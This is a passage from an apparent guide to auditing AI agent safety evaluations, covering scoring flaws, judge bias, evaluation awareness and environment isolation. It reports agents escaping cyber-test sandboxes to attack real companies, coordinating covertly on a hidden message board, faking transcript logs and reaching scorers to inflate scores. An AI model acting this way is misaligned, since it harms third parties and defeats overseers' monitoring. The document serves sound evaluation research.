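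OpenAI reports a 100-fold drop in compromised infrastructure between its research setup and its ChatGPT setup, which as a ratio is much larger than ShellBench's gap between scaffolds. The ratio is hard to interpret because OpenAI's summary of the July 2026 incident gives neither the rates nor the number of runs. A fall from 50% to 0.5% is 100-fold, but so is a fall from 3% to 0.03%, which is about the same as ShellBench's gap in percentage points. OpenAI also writes only that the rate "can drop" this much, so the figure could be typical or the largest one it saw.

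If a behaviour never occurs in *n* runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that a rate is below 0.03% therefore takes about 10,000 runs in which the behaviour never occurs.

A large effect is still plausible. OpenAI ran the original evaluations without the protections it gives customers, which include system prompts, scaffolds, an automatic reviewer and safety classifiers. ShellBench compared five scaffolds as shipped. A research setup may well differ from a product more than products differ from one another, although neither source tested this.

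Both comparisons also change several things at once. Koc and colleagues note that each scaffold has its own prompt, tools and way of running the agent, so they can't tell which one causes a difference. To separate the causes of its 100-fold effect, OpenAI could swap the system prompts between the research and product scaffolds and test both again. If the system prompt produced most of the fall, a customer who uses the model with a different prompt would lose most of the protection.

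*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, designed to show what risks a team of agents adds. It reduces the team to a single agent and keeps the task format, logging, access checks, scoring and judge the same. But the single-agent version has no rules about communication or leaks between agents, so a fair comparison would count only violations that are possible in both versions.

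### Hints that the scene is a test

To find out whether a model recognised the test, an auditor can start by searching the trajectories for remarks such as "this may be an evaluation". But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a more direct measure. They paired each test transcript with a transcript of real use and asked a language model which one was the test. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which it chose wrongly, so 50% would mean it did no better than guessing. They applied this to 50 Petri audits in which a coding agent was given an impossible software test and told not to edit it. When Petri's auditing model invented the whole setting, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditing model could draw on real system prompts, tool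 definitions and codebases.

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more, but the uncertainty was large. This is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests. But the judge still picked out the test in about two-thirds of pairs, and a model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain nobody is testing it might not have been fooled.

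Real prompts and tools don't always make a test more convincing. Kissane and colleagues also tried a scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With real prompts and tools, the win rate stayed near 0% because the story itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the story raised the win rate to 15.0%, and combining the two changes raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests, so the subject matter would raise some suspicion in real use too.

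To separate suspicion of the scaffold from suspicion of the scenario, Souly and colleagues ran ordinary tasks from their own use of Claude Code through their imitation of it. Most of the models did no better than chance at telling these runs from real ones, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the scaffold was fairly convincing. But the models still recognised that they were being tested when scenarios in the same scaffold invited them to sabotage safety research. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without prompting in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first.

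Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of not being caught. Their result supports the claim that the models did not sabotage these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do in a real laboratory, in large part because of the models' suspicions that they were being tested.

In the hospital test, the auditor could pair trajectories with logs from a real operations agent, if a hospital is willing to share them. An easier check is to remove obvious clues, such as an officer who never replies, and see whether deletions become more common. Having the officer reply also gives the model a permitted way to proceed, so the auditor would need another version in which the officer replies and refuses.

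### When a scaffold difference undermines a finding

A finding fails if the model never had what the claim assumes, such as the rule it supposedly broke or the option it supposedly rejected. Wording the claim more narrowly doesn't make the original valid, because the runs didn't test it. Gringras's map-reduce result can't show that splitting up a task makes models more biased or less truthful, since most of the models regained much of their lost score once they could see the options. The lower scores still accurately describe that scaffold, and anyone who deployed it unchanged could expect them.

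If the model received its inputs intact and did what the log records, a different rate in another scaffold usually only narrows the claim, as with OpenAI's research figure.

Some claims cannot be narrowed, though. A claim that a model's rate of harm is below a safety limit fails if a scaffold that people use pushes the rate above it. A general ranking of two models fails if a reasonable change of scaffold reverses it. By contrast, a claim that a model sometimes does something harmful needs only one sound setup in which it does.

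For the hospital test, the runs with a clearer prompt and a way to stop would show whether the original setup caused the deletions. If deletions by name fell from 15 in 100 to 2, the evidence would no longer support the general claim that the model destroys protected records when a task requires it, only the narrower claim that it does so when its instructions conflict and it has no way to stop. If they fell to 13, chance could explain the change, and the auditor would have little reason to blame the prompt.

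## Checking how runs are scored

Two auditors who agree on everything an agent did in a run can still report different results, because the scorer determines how much of the record counts. A scorer's code is easiest to check in the order it runs, from loading the evidence to averaging the labels. Crashes, refusals and unfinished runs also need labels, and the rule for them is often in a different file.

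### What evidence the scorer reads

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent adds a SLEEP command to a database query and uses the reply time to infer what the database contains. The scorer searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues fixed this and one other fault, which together had inflated agents' results by 33 percentage points.

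A scorer can also check too little. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a desktop computer, checks only the parts of the final state that matter for the task, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. Any scorer that checks only the final state or final answer misses harm that leaves no trace there, such as opening a confidential file.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessAudit, which checks the whole trajectory of a run. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests, such as processing a refund, that a small team of agents handles together. Each agent has a role, and a hidden list for each role marks tools as required, forbidden or unnecessary. After the run, a program compares every tool call and message with the rules. A run starts with a score of 1 in each of three areas: ordinary tools, tools that open records or other resources, and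 sharing information. Each serious violation lowers the score in its area by 0.30 and each minor one by 0.15, down to a minimum of 0. The run's "safety adherence" is the average of the three scores.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scaffold. Among runs that completed at least 80% of the task, average safety adherence ranged from 0.30 to 0.76. A scorer that measured only task completion would have rated all of these runs highly.

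Calling a tool that the role didn't need is a minor violation, and each call subtracts 0.15 from an area's score, so seven calls to the same harmless tool reduce the score to 0. The figures of 24% to 70% therefore don't mean that this share of the actions was unsafe. Long runs also lose more points, which probably explains part of the paper's finding that agents that complete more of the task are less safe.

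The safety adherence score also omits a violation that the paper emphasises, which is using a permitted tool to open the wrong patient's record. According to the appendix, this mistake lowers only a separate score assigned by a judge model. Resource access was the weakest area for all ten combinations, which the paper attributes to agents applying reasonable tools to the wrong records. But the score for that area counts calls to tools the role shouldn't have used, so it can't support this explanation. The paper also gives the best overall score as 0.32 in the text but 0.41 in the table.

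### Unreadable replies, crashes and refusals

Parsing errors can be very large, as with the faulty text pattern that produced Gringras's 48-point gap. Even when the parser works as intended, its developers have to decide how to handle replies it can't parse.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in material they read, such as a product review. A reply was invalid if it broke the required format, repeated the tool call the user had asked for, or had no real content. Zhan and colleagues excluded invalid replies from their main score because they could not class them as successful or failed attacks. They disclosed this and reported the rate over all replies in an appendix. The main score can still mislead readers if someone quotes it without the share of replies it covers.

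A crashed run can look perfectly safe, because an agent whose program never starts makes no forbidden tool calls. HarnessAudit flags any run with no tool calls and no final output, since this usually means that the harness failed or the logs are missing. It also has an option to skip the judge model, which sets the judge's share of the task-completion score to zero. Re-scoring the runs with that option on will therefore make the agents look less capable than the published results suggest.

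Refusals are harder to score. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport from a seller on the dark web, plus variants of those tasks. The harm score for a task is the share of its criteria that the agent meets. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a separate judge checks all of the agent's messages and marks the task as refused if any of them contains a refusal. An agent that orders the passport and then says it cannot help with forgery could therefore get full marks for harm and still count as refusing.

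Andriushchenko and colleagues scored completion as well as refusal because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) stop the model from refusing but leave it unable to do the task well. Counting refusals alone would make such a jailbreak look more dangerous than it is. But the average harm score doesn't account for refusals, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails can get the same score as one that declines. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that completes half of the tasks from one that half-completes all of them.

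The auditor should also check which runs a refusal rate covers. Some replies contain only a tool call, with no text that could be a refusal. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how agents decide to use tools, includes these replies in the total. Leaving them out would make the models appear to refuse more often.

### When a model is the judge

Andriushchenko and colleagues limited their judge model to narrow questions because judges can be biased, poorly calibrated and open to manipulation. In the passport task, code checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. The judge decides only whether the email requests a passport for the named person. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* instead describes the benchmark as one in which the judge receives the task, the rubric and the agent's output and returns the score.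 Someone who relied on that description would greatly overestimate how much the results depend on the judge. The grading functions are public, so an auditor can count how many criteria use the judge.

The judge's prompt determines what its labels mean. Liu and colleagues print theirs in full. The prompt for judging completion describes each quarter-point on a scale from 0 to 1 and includes an instruction not to consider safety. If the judge gives a single score for both completion and safety, nobody can tell afterwards which one lowered it.

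A judge's labels also need checking against other sources. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, uses GPT-4o-mini both as the judge and as one of the models under test. To address this, the paper compares the judge with models from other developers and tests whether it favours its own output. It also compares the judge's labels with those of human annotators who could not see them, and with a measure that uses no judge.

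*Before Retrieval Begins* used GPT-4o as its main judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same sample. GPT-4o labelled 78% of replies harmful and Gemini 79%. The two were about equally strict overall, but they could still disagree on as many as 43 of every 100 replies if they never called the same reply harmless. The auditor should therefore ask how often the judges agreed on individual replies. GPT-4.1, one of the tested models, comes from the same company as the main judge, so the study also had Claude re-score all 125 GPT-4.1 replies in the analysis.

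The study's judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and a reply counted as harmful if it scored 3 or higher. This threshold includes content that is merely related to the request. The paper recalculates its results with a threshold of 4. Any audit of a graded scale should include this kind of recalculation, which needs no new runs.

Irrelevant details can also affect a judge. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied guard models, which approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. The study used 64 recorded steps from AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, which puts the attacker's text inside a tag labelled "INFORMATION". In earlier results, Claude Haiku 4.5 had blocked 74% of safe steps whose records contained the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The tag might not have caused this difference, since the records differed in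 other ways too.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed one detail at a time and ran the guard three times on each version of each step. They reworded the tag, replaced tool names with meaningless codes or, as a control, changed only the layout of the data. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of blocked steps.

| Change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.33 | 0.00 |
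| Tools renamed | +11.46 | +1.04 |
| Layout only | −1.56 | +1.04 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the changes affected only its false alarms. Even so, its measured accuracy was 73% on the original records, 82% with the new tag and 62% with the renamed tools. Luna hardly changed, although it too had blocked safe steps more often when the tag was present.

Neither edit was entirely neutral. The new tag described the text as untrusted external content, and a meaningless tool name may be a reasonable ground for suspicion. No human reviewers checked that the edits preserved the meaning. The experiment also used a small set of steps and a guard picked because it seemed sensitive to the tag. The results are good evidence that wording can change a guard's decisions, but they don't show how common this is. An auditor would have to repeat the test on the judge that produced the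 labels.

### How labels become one number

The same study shows how much the averaging method can affect a score. Another guard, TS-Guard, had judged 731 steps from AgentHarm runs. The standard score for this kind of task is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard catches). TS-Guard's F1 was 0.902 when every step counted equally.

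The 72 harmful runs had about seven steps each, while the 125 harmless ones averaged fewer than two. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every run equal weight, F1 fell to 0.719. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe items caught and the share of safe items passed, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776. Neither weighting is wrong, but a claim about how well a guard handles whole tasks needs the one that counts every run equally.

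### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew on problems like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 checks on tasks, scoring and reporting. They applied it to ten popular tests of ability. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The errors changed estimates of agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

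The faults made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld's web-browser section, 13 of the 46 tasks had broken because the websites had changed since the test came out, which made one leading agent's score 28 points too low. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, agents could score 100% without doing any task because they could access the scorer's files.

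The checklist needs to be used with some care because it gives every check one point, however serious the fault. Zhu and colleagues also contradict themselves about WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites. The main text criticises WebArena for not validating its judge model, but the appendix awards it the point for doing so.

Nine of the ten benchmarks didn't report how a trivial agent would score, which is surprising because finding out takes almost no effort. Two of the four tests below use such an agent, and all four work on evaluations of safety as well as ability. They are particularly revealing when applied to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), an audit that ran R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo with their official code on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

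### Score an agent that does nothing

The auditor replaces the model with a program that stops immediately, then scores the run as usual. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, this program passes 38% of the time, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The program passes tasks with impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, because the scorer counts these tasks as successes if the database stays the same.

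In a safety test, an agent that does nothing should cause no harm. If the hospital scorer found records missing after such a run, something other than the agent must have deleted them. The agent should therefore get a perfect safety score, but this also means that a model can score well without doing anything useful.

In Wang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. It scored 0.89, where 1 means that the agent met none of the harmful criteria. It is a small model and gave the fewest valid replies on InjecAgent. The average score doesn't show whether it refused most of the AgentHarm tasks or tried them and failed. AgentHarm's harmless version of each task helps separate these explanations. For example, if a model fails both to order a fake passport and to report a lost one, it probably lacks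 the skill for the harmful task.

### Score an agent that always gives the same answer

*R-Judge* (2024) tests whether a model can recognise danger in records of other agents' runs. The model labels each record safe or unsafe, and the leaderboard ranks models by F1.

Suppose a program labels every record unsafe, and let π be the share of records that really are unsafe. The program catches all of them, so its recall is 1. The share of its verdicts that are correct is π, so its precision is π. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum:

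F1 = (2 × π × 1) / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, 301 of the 571 records were unsafe, so π is 0.527 and labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. R-Judge compares models with random guessing, which would score only about 0.51 on these records.

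F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so two models that treat safe records very differently can have similar scores. o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B passed 4% of them, and its published error rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. Their balanced accuracies were 0.76 and 0.52, where always giving the same answer scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a known property of F1, and it doesn't make R-Judge's records useless. The auditor can ask for the four counts behind the score: unsafe records caught, unsafe records missed, safe records passed and safe records wrongly flagged.

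The formula also helps explain the apparent decline in TS-Guard's F1 from step-level to run-level scoring. Unsafe steps made up 72% of all steps, but only 37% of runs were harmful, so always answering "unsafe" scores 0.836 by step and 0.535 by run. TS-Guard's lead over that baseline grew from 0.07 to 0.18, so its F1 fell because a smaller share of the items were unsafe, not because it got worse at classifying them.

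An agent's equivalent of a constant answer is to output everything it can find. On τ-bench, an agent that prints the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks. That is slightly more than an agent that does nothing, because a few tasks only require certain words to appear in the reply.

An auditor can also try a slightly cleverer rule. On the AgentDojo steps, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that uses only the tool's name and returns the most common label for that tool. Its F1 was 0.901. When they tested it on a subject area not used to build it, such as banking, F1 fell to 0.495, mainly because most tools appear in only one area. A guard could therefore score high on this data by learning which tools usually go with attacks. The result doesn't show that any guard does so, but it is a good reason to test guards on unfamiliar areas.

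### Score hand-written good and bad runs

The auditor writes several short trajectories whose correct labels are obvious and passes them to the scorer. Some should be typical, and others should fall close to the line between safe and harmful.

Under AgentHarm's published code for the passport task, an agent would score 0.75 for harm if it searched for a forger, opened the forger's page, and emailed the address on it to say that it would not order a passport. It would meet three of the four criteria by using the right tools in the right order and writing to the right address. This exact case may never occur, but it shows that partial credit can go to steps that are harmful only if the agent finishes the job.

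For the hospital scorer, which compares the audit folder before and after each run, useful examples would include:

- The agent deletes only temporary files.
- It deletes the audit folder by name.
- It moves the folder intact to another disk.
- It deletes the folder and then restores it from a backup.
- It emails the records to a stranger and leaves the folder in place.

The scorer would get the first two right. It would probably label the move as destruction and would miss both the temporary deletion and the leak. The leak doesn't affect a claim about deleting records, but it would undermine a claim that the model handled them safely.

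The checklist recommends a related test, which is to run an automatic solver designed to complete every task correctly. If the solver fails, either a task is impossible or the scorer is rejecting correct work. Trial runs can also expose tasks that are too easy. On CVE-Bench, agents succeeded at one kind of attack so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. The task was to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact it directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

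### Count invalid outputs both ways

When a score covers only valid outputs, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest values the full score could have. Suppose a test produces *n* outputs, *v* of them valid, and the model behaves safely in *s* of the valid ones. The safe share of all outputs is then between *s*/*n*, if every invalid output was unsafe, and (*s* + *n* − *v*)/*n*, if every invalid output was safe. The difference between these values is the share of outputs that were invalid.

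Wang and colleagues measured how often models gave valid replies on InjecAgent, using 300 cases per model. The share ranged from 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for o3-mini. Llama-3.1-8B gave 116 valid replies and resisted the attack in 37 of them. The official score counts only valid replies, so it is 37/116, or 31.9%. The score would be 37/300, or 12.3%, if the 184 invalid replies counted as successful attacks, and 221/300, or 73.7%, if they counted as safe.

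| Model | Valid replies | Attacks resisted, valid replies only | Possible range over all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3–73.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.3% | 76.9% | 61.0–81.7% |
| Nova Pro | 91.7% | 60.4% | 55.3–63.7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku looks 45 points safer than Llama-3.1-8B when only valid replies are counted. But their ranges of possible scores overlap, so this comparison depends on what the invalid replies were. Even Llama-3.1-8B's best possible score is lower than o3-mini's, so the comparison between those two models holds whatever the invalid replies were.

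Zhan and colleagues' rate over all replies counts invalid replies as failed attacks, which corresponds to the top of the range. This is often realistic, because an agent usually does nothing when the software can't read its reply. But a more lenient parser might extract the tool call from a badly formatted reply and execute it. Invalid replies were more common among models that did worse on tests of general knowledge, so excluding these replies affects weak models more than strong ones.

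Inspecting the invalid outputs can narrow the range, and so can other evidence. In the hospital test, the scorer also compared the folders in the 20 dropped runs and found nothing missing, so the deletion rate is 24%. Without that comparison, we could only say that the rate was between 24% and 44%.

### When safety benchmarks disagree

Two safety benchmarks may rank the same models differently even when their scorers are sound. Wang and colleagues had results for 18 models on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table gives the ranks of four of these models, with 1 as the safest. The R-Judge column ranks models by how many safe records they correctly passed.

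| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |

An auditor should be very sceptical of any claimed relationship between benchmarks that relies on a handful of models. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02. At an early stage, with only seven models, it had been −0.64, where −1 would mean a fully reversed order. That seemed to suggest a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also tend to see danger where there is none. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the result for 18 isn't stable, since leaving out a single developer's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

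The benchmarks test different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them is invalid. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises danger in another agent's run, InjecAgent tests whether it obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out a harmful request from its own user. A model could do well on one and badly on another. To show that a benchmark is invalid, an auditor needs evidence about that benchmark, such as a high score for giving the same answer every time.

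Comparing a benchmark with another test of the same behaviour is more informative. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate set of harmful requests that used jailbreaks. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two more models had no usable AgentHarm result, but including them with any possible score would keep the correlation between +0.46 and +0.78. This supports reading AgentHarm as a measure of compliance with harmful requests. AgentDojo could have provided a similar check on InjecAgent, since both test hidden instructions, but only five models completed AgentDojo.

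None of the safety scores was clearly related to success on ordinary customer-service tasks after controlling for general knowledge. But with about 20 models, the analysis could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The audit also ran each model only once on each benchmark. A developer choosing the "safer" of two models would do better to decide which of these behaviours matters for the product and compare the models on that.

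## Checking that the test environment was sealed and the scorer out of reach

These checks on scoring depend on the assumption that the agent couldn't access the scorer. In most evaluations, nobody tests that assumption or the broader one that the agent could access only what the designers intended. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had reached real companies' systems.

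An agent that can leave the test environment may find the answer elsewhere, get help from other agents, or harm people who have nothing to do with the test. If it can read or change the scorer, a high score may mean only that it did so. An agent can do any of this without bad intent. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that what matters for a measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or knew the solution was unwanted. Judging whether the model behaved badly requires different evidence.

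### What to verify

| What to verify | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network rules, as deployed | A connection test from inside the agent's container, and network logs from the dates of the runs |
| Credentials | A search of the container for passwords, keys and tokens, with a list of what each one opens |
| Reset between runs | A hash of the starting state of every run, and a marker file left in one run and searched for in the next |
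| Separation of runs | Two containers running at once, one leaving markers wherever it can write and the other looking for them |
| Location of answers and scoring code | The agent account's permissions on those files, hashes of the files before and after a run, and a search of the trajectories for a unique string planted among the answers |

For the connection test, the auditor starts the container exactly as the harness does, with the same image, account and network, and runs a short program that tries to contact a server the auditor controls. If the server receives anything, the container can reach the outside. Reading the configuration file can't replace this test, because the file shows only how the container was meant to be set up. The test result applies only to the day it was run, so the auditor needs the network logs to check older evaluation results.

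If a container fails to connect to the internet, that shows only that the direct route is closed. The containers in OpenAI's tests had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox before the incident. The auditor should therefore list every service the container can reach, then find out what each service can reach and who else uses it.

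An open connection can be a deliberate part of the test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's accidental exposure with a UK AISI test in which the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI learned from UK AISI in August that models had still gone beyond the scope of the institute's testing in some cases. The auditor needs a written statement of what was in scope to compare with what the agent could reach.

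The credentials given to agents matter even when every security control works. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the package service, and according to its technical report on the incident, this login alone was enough for them to start leaving each other messages.

A failed reset can distort a score without misconduct. Suppose the hospital server failed to restore the audit folder after ten of the runs that deleted it. The agent in each following run would have had no folder to delete, and the scorer would have recorded those ten runs as harmless.

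The auditor should also ask for any security alerts from the weeks of the runs. On 27 June, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Anyone who later cited a score from that evaluation would have wanted to see the alert.

### Claude models on the open internet

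Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs for signs of internet access. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve secret information from a simulated machine. The prompts told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Unlike OpenAI's agents, its models got out through an open connection, a fault that a simple connection test is good at finding.

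The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a seventh run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

Because the connection was open, the model could have used anything on the internet, so a captured flag doesn't show that it broke into the simulated machine unaided. A missed flag may reflect a broken exercise rather than a lack of skill, since in five of the six runs first reported, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to real ones. Evaluators should read each run before including its result in an average.

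*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. In July, Anthropic had largely attributed the models' conduct to the misconfiguration, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the simulation. In revising this view, Anthropic also regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

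Much of the new evidence came from resampling, or restarting a recorded run from a chosen point, often after editing what the model sees. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single tool results without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system.

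Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The other, an internal research model, stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic cautiously presented this as a sign that newer models might respond better. But when researchers resampled the run, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

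Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The misconfiguration explains how the models had the opportunity, and the false statement in the prompt explains some of their early confusion. Neither explains why Mythos 5 carried on as the evidence became clearer. In the models' favour, the prompts never specified which systems were in scope, and the models kept to the assigned exercise and didn't hide what they had done. A fair description of the finding has to mention both the faulty environment and the models' conduct.

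Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The figures are therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how often any would attack a real company.

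### OpenAI's agents and their message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

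That makes it very hard to say how likely an agent was to attack. The 700 were 58% of the agents on the board. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Among all the agents launched, the share was below 4%, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. None of these figures is the rate at which an agent working alone would attack, because the agents recruited one another and shared what they had found.

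Communication between runs also makes the results less precise than those from the same number of independent runs. If the outcomes of any two of *n* runs have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent runs. For 1,200 runs and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 20 independent runs, so an error margin calculated for 1,200 would be far too narrow.

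Neither a pass nor a failure on ExploitGym reliably showed whether an agent could exploit the software. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to derive the expected answers. They didn't submit them because the published test also checks how an agent obtained its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so according to METR the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting those answers. Some agents also abandoned their own tasks to run experiments for the group and broke their runs in the process, so their failures didn't show inability.

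Two published figures suggest the problem may go back further. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators' estimate also holds for tasks, models have at some point correctly answered between about 70 and 160 "impossible" ones. The estimate may be too high, or models may have found a different weakness in the same software. But they could also have obtained the answers from somewhere else, so an auditor should read those runs first.

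Impossible tasks contributed to the breach as well as the scoring problem. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. In most of Anthropic's runs, models similarly searched more widely after they had trouble reaching the intended target. So an auditor who finds impossible tasks has more reason to check the test environment's boundary.

The logs need checking too, because some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, though more careful ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those METR received,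 or if OpenAI counted only some kinds of tampering. An auditor of a similar test should ask which process wrote the log and whether the agent could have interfered with it.

METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of its research computers and obtained login tokens for the service that stores its secrets. Such access could let an agent change an evaluation's settings or read its scoring code. Any later result from the same systems therefore needs evidence that agents could not do either.

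That evidence has to cover shared services as well as containers. Also on 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to the package service by using material that earlier agents had left there. Giving the second model full credit for that access would overstate what it could do from a clean start.

### How common these faults are in released benchmarks

Public benchmarks have similar weaknesses, and exploiting them seldom takes an attack as elaborate as the one in July. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which has a coding agent read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect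 scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

The flaws fall into eight classes:

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs material that the agent wrote |
| Prompt injection | The agent's output can give instructions to a judge model |
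| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the right words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An agent can meet the criteria without doing the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

The paper turns these classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. An extended version of BenchJack alternates between attacking a benchmark and repairing it, which reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10% on four benchmarks. For WebArena and OSWorld, the share fell to zero within three rounds, meaning that BenchJack could find no more exploits, though a stronger attacker might.

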